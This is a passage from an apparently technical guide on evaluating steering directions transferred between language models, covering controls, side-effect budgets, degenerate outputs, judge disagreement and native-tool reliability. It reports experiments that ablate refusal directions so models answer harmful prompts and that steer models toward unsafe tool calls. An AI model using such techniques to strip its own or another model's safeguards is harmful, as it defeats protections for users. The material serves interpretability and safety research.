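The counts are noisy as well. When Syed ran the fine-tuned models again without steering, the number of answers with code changed by 5 to 11. The smallest effect in the table, 13, is hardly larger than that, and Syed's threshold for calling an effect causal, 2 fewer answers, is too low.

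Another control in the same work is worth copying, although its result looks suspicious. Syed fine-tuned a Qwen model on secure code to check that the direction doesn't merely reflect fine-tuning. The resulting direction separated the two sets of activations with 50.0% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0. Two sets of activations always differ along the line between their means unless the means coincide, so an effect of zero suggests that this fine-tuning hardly changed the model, or that the new weights were not active in the run.

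### Directions from shuffled labels

Activations vary mostly within a small part of the space, and a random vector lies mostly outside it. A stricter control uses the same activations and recipe as the tool but shuffles the labels among the texts. If the resulting direction also works, the labels may have contributed little.

In their three larger models, Bonás and colleagues ran this control and also tested a direction built from whether the model calls any tool, harmful or not. They gave all directions the same length and applied them at the same layer. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with an unsafe call. For random directions, it gives the largest of three changes.

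| Direction | Qwen3.5-27B, added | Ministral-3-14B, added | Ministral-3-14B, subtracted | Llama-3.1-70B, added | Llama-3.1-70B, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | +76.01 | +3.62 | −7.65 | +27.50 | −35.15 |
| Native | not tested | +7.38 | −10.54 | +45.75 | −29.92 |
| Any tool call | +19.00 | +8.00 | −10.29 | +41.38 | −28.41 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | −0.12 | +6.78 | +46.50 | −17.55 |
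| Random | 0.00 | +0.12 | +1.63 | −0.50 | −1.01 |

In Llama-3.1-70B, adding the shuffled direction raised unsafe calls by 19 points more than adding the transferred one. The interval for this gap is 7 to 29 points, so the choice of test scenarios doesn't explain it. The gap might come from how Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels. They shuffled only once and exchanged labels only between equal-sized groups of related scenarios, so groups without a partner kept their original labels.

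A single shuffle can produce a strong direction by luck. The recipe is a weighted sum of activations, so if the texts differ mainly along one axis, almost any weights give a vector near that axis, pointing one way or the other. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along each of 100 others. A shuffled direction then has a better than even chance of lying within 60 degrees of the axis or its opposite. Here the axis may be the model's readiness to act on a request, since the direction for any tool call works about as well as the native one. The sign does seem to vary, since adding the shuffled direction in Llama-3.1-8B lowered unsafe calls by 27 points. Comparing the real direction with the full range of results from 20 or more shuffles would give a much clearer answer.

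The evidence for a specific transfer is therefore weak when the direction is added to Llama-3.1-70B. It is better when the direction is subtracted, because the transferred direction then had a larger effect than any control. The evidence looks strongest in Qwen, but the shuffled direction lowered Qwen's accuracy on ordinary tool use by 25 points, so the model may have been too damaged under that control to make any valid call.

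### The native tool at its own best strength

When added at equal strength, the direction transferred to Llama-3.1-70B had 60% of the native direction's effect. But the procedure for choosing strengths allowed the native direction to be added at twice the strength, which raised unsafe calls by 76.82 points. The transferred direction's effect was only 36% of that. The 36% figure is the one that matters for choosing between the two tools, though the 60% figure is more informative about the map.

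A ratio at one strength is also misleading when the transferred direction only needs a higher strength to have the same effect. Suppose refusal under the native direction rises linearly from 0% at strength 2 to 100% at strength 6, and refusal under the transferred direction does the same one unit later, from strength 3 to 7. Recovery is then 50% at strength 4, 75% at strength 6 and 100% at strength 7. Armstrong and colleagues measured the whole curve for refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, averaged over ten targets. Without steering, the targets refused 2%.

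| Direction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 9 | 27 | 66 | 88 | 74 |
| Transferred, general text and task prompts | 10 | 28 | 67 | 80 | 67 |
| Transferred, general text | 7 | 21 | 45 | 62 | 53 |
| Random source direction through the map | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In these averages, the direction from the general map has about 70% of the native effect at every strength, but its recovery at each target's chosen strength averages only 54%. The chosen strength is the lowest at which the native direction makes the target refuse half of the prompts. The curve is usually steep there, which probably explains some of the difference.

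Pinto compares chat and agent settings within one model by fitting an S-shaped curve to each and reporting the difference between their half-effect strengths. The same method would suit comparing a transferred direction with a native one, but it needs an upper limit on strength. In OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent setting was almost complete at strength 30 but had vanished at 43 because the model's output had collapsed. The half-effect strength for the agent setting was 20 units higher than for chat according to the fitted curves, but 4 units lower when both were read directly from the data.

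### Side effects on neutral text

Equal length is a crude way to make two pushes comparable, because some directions disturb a model much more than others. Sadeghi and Becker instead give each direction the same side-effect budget. They run neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without steering and compute

K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(t)·log(p₀(t) / p(t)),

where p₀(t) is the probability of next token t without steering, p(t) is the probability with it, and the sum runs over all tokens. K is zero if steering changes nothing. If a model is undecided between two words and steering shifts the probabilities from 50/50 to 60/40, K is 0.020. A shift to 70/30 gives 0.087, so doubling the shift makes K about four times as large.

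For this reason, they interpolate in the square root of K. Suppose the budget is 0.04, and a direction has an effect of 10 points at K = 0.01 and 30 points at K = 0.09. The square root of the budget is 0.2, which is halfway between the square roots of the two K values, 0.1 and 0.3, so the interpolated effect is 20 points. They set each budget to the K that the native direction produces at a moderate strength.

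Under this rule, a random direction that disturbs the predictions less than the real one gets a longer push, which makes it a harder control to beat. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the native "unknown" direction raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while random directions with the same K raised it by 7, 9 and 1. But the budget covers only neutral text, so two directions with the same K can still damage a particular task by different amounts.

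### Broken text and lost abilities

Automatic scoring can count a broken model as a success. When Armstrong and colleagues removed Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction, every answer was repetitive, but the scores were those of a successful ablation. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 89% to zero, and a safety classifier labelled 91% of the answers unsafe. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and repetitive text can easily contain none.

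They therefore count an answer as degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if fewer than 30% of its words are distinct, and they dropped Gemma-2-27B as a target for ablation. Under transferred directions, at most 0.4% of answers were degenerate on average. The rule is easy to apply but misses fluent nonsense, so reading a sample of answers is still worthwhile.

A steered model can also lose an ability and still write well. Bonás and colleagues reject any steering strength that lowers accuracy on ordinary tool use by more than 5 points, or that raises the rate of malformed, truncated, unreadable or repetitive answers by more than 5 points. They choose the strength on 86 tasks, where 5 points is only about four tasks, so a strength could pass or fail by chance. In the final check on 914 other tasks, no native or transferred direction lowered accuracy by more than 2.84 points at its chosen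 strength, but all of these tasks were in English, whereas the harmful requests came in five languages.

### A second judge

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an answer shows the behaviour. In the Llama-3.1-70B tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 judged the same 952 responses and disagreed on 561 of them, or 59%. For the five other models, they disagreed on 9% to 34% of a smaller sample.

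The totals suggest that the 59% disagreement rate reflects a difference in strictness rather than near-random labelling. Claude labelled 871 of the 952 responses unsafe and Grok labelled 324, a difference of 547. Since they disagreed on 561 responses, Claude must have been the stricter judge in 554 of them and Grok in 7. Claude therefore agreed with nearly all of Grok's unsafe labels.

This explains why the relative reduction in unsafe calls hardly depended on the judge, although the reduction in percentage points varied threefold. Recovery is also a ratio, so it should be less sensitive to the judge's strictness than the raw effect is, if the same judge scores both the transferred and the native tool. *PRISM* has no human labels to check either judge against.

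The second measure can use a different method from the first. Armstrong and colleagues checked their phrase matching with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which labelled 33% to 54% of answers unsafe after ablation with transferred directions, 53% with native directions, and 6% to 8% with random directions or no ablation. Syed checked the code-detection rule against 60 hand-labelled answers and found no errors. However, counting answers that contain code, even accurately, doesn't measure how many answers are harmful.

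### How reliable native tools are

Recovery is measured against the native tool, but native steering is often unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues report that Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector's reliability depends on how coherently its training data represent the behaviour. Pinto cites later work by Gao and colleagues (2026), who attribute steering sensitivity to the individual prompt. If that is right, two directions with the same average effect may work on different prompts.

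The native direction's effect can also depend on the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the native direction raised the share of responses that proposed an unsafe call by 20 points. When Bonás and colleagues used different tasks and let models carry out the calls in simulated environments, the same direction raised the share of unsafe runs by 5.5 points (interval −2 to 14). In Ministral-3-8B, the effect was larger in the simulated environments, at 16 points compared with 6 for proposed calls.

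Recovery depends on how researchers build the native direction. Phi-3-mini refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Removing its single native direction lowers this to 12%, but removing a separate native direction at each layer lowers it only to 48%. Removing transferred directions, one for each layer, lowers it to 33%. The transferred directions therefore recover 133% of the effect of the layer-by-layer native directions, but 74% of the effect of the single one.

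The usual native direction, the difference of means, may not be the best one either. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found directions that steered 27% to 56% more strongly at the same side effect. A transferred direction with 70% of the usual native effect would have only 45% to 55% of the effect of these. (The advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to build the direction matched those used to test it.)

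One way to deal with this is to build a second native tool and measure how much of the first one's effect it recovers. Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt refusal directions in the target models from different prompts, and these recovered 95% to 100% of the original native effect. A transferred refusal direction that recovers 95% is therefore about as good as a second native one. For a behaviour whose native directions vary more, a transferred direction that recovers only 80% might also match a second native one.

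### Transferring a tool or rebuilding it

A transfer that passes every test may still have been unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues compared transferred tools with native ones, which they built directly in the target from the texts they had added to the map. They built each native tool once with labels and once without, using the direction along which the texts vary most for the version without labels. The table gives recovery in per cent, except for sentiment, where it gives the difference from the native probe's accuracy in percentage points.

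| Tool | Texts | Transferred | Rebuilt with labels | Rebuilt without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 prompts per class | 103 | 97 | 92 |
| Refusal | 256 prompts per class | 102 | 100 | 97 |
| ARC | 10 questions | 44 | 70 | −76 |
| ARC | 25 questions | 65 | 86 | −43 |
| ARC | 200 questions | 88 | 109 | −14 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91 | 96 | 81 |
| TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98 | 101 | 86 |
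| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 | −12.7 | −22.3 |
| Sentiment | 25 reviews | −3.7 | −2.5 | −22.3 |
| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 | +1.6 | −22.3 |

For refusal, a direction built directly in the target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts gets 97%. Transfer gets 103%, probably because the source model's direction comes from 128 prompts per class. That six-point gain hardly justifies fitting a map, and even the version "without labels" requires knowing which prompts are harmful to set the direction's sign.

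The transferred ARC direction reaches 88% with 200 unlabelled questions, and 25 labelled questions give 86%. The transfer is therefore about as useful as 25 labels, and labelling 25 school science questions probably takes less work. The sentiment probe has a clear advantage with 10 reviews but none with 25.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that transferred probes and correctness directions outperform anything that can be derived from the target model's unlabelled activations. They tried only one method of finding a direction without labels, so their evidence doesn't support a claim about all such methods.

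The labels for all three tools stay valid in every model, so transfer should save more for tools that need new labels for each model, such as the "unknown" direction. Even for those, it makes sense to check first how few labels are enough. If 50 questions give nearly the same direction as 4,000, rebuilding the tool takes far less work than building the original did.

### Choosing a source without labels

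Someone who has several source models but no task prompts can use Armstrong and colleagues' label-free check, which picks the source whose mapped activations change the target's next-token probabilities least. For refusal, this raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, half the gain that always choosing the best source would bring. The check takes 900 ordinary prompts, and its results can be reused for any tool at the same layer with the same prompt format.

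The score should be compared only between sources for the same target, because targets differ in how strongly they react to any mapped activation. Its correlation with refusal recovery was −0.46 within a target but a weak −0.35 across all pairs, where the interval includes zero. For the correctness directions, the score was also useful across targets, with correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA.

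With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the map, average recovery was 102%, so there is then little reason to rank sources for refusal. (The coverage score answers a different question, whether the texts suit the tool.)

### Symptoms, causes and checks

The table lists common results of a transfer, including some from earlier steps such as fitting the map.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
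|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length work as well | The push is too strong, or any disturbance removes the behaviour | Cut the vector to the native direction's length; count degenerate answers |
| Random source directions work once they go through the map | The map sends most directions to the same few | Compute cosines between mapped random directions; fit the map on more varied text |
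| A direction from shuffled labels works as well | The labelled texts differ mainly along one axis, or the shuffle left labels in place | Shuffle at least 20 times and apply each direction with both signs |
| The transferred direction matches the native one almost exactly | The map was fitted on the texts that define the concept | Fit the map on other texts |
| The transferred tool does nothing, but the native one works | The texts don't cover the tool, the push is too weak, or the conversion rule is wrong | Compute the coverage score; add task prompts; try a wider range of strengths |
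| The native tool does nothing either | The target doesn't respond at that layer, or the behaviour is too rare to measure | Try other depths; count how often the behaviour occurs without steering |
| Recovery changes greatly with strength | The transferred direction needs a stronger or weaker push | Measure both curves and compare half-effect strengths |
| Recovery is far above 100% | The native tool is weak or past its best strength | Report raw effects; use the native tool at its own best strength; build a second one |
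| The score is excellent, but the answers repeat themselves | Steering has broken the model | Measure side effects on neutral text; test other abilities; read a sample |
| The effect changes with the judge | The judges differ in strictness, or the behaviour is poorly defined | Use one judge for both tools; compare relative changes; label a sample by hand |
| A probe ranks texts well but flags far too many or too few | The threshold came from the source | Reset it on harmless prompts run through the target |
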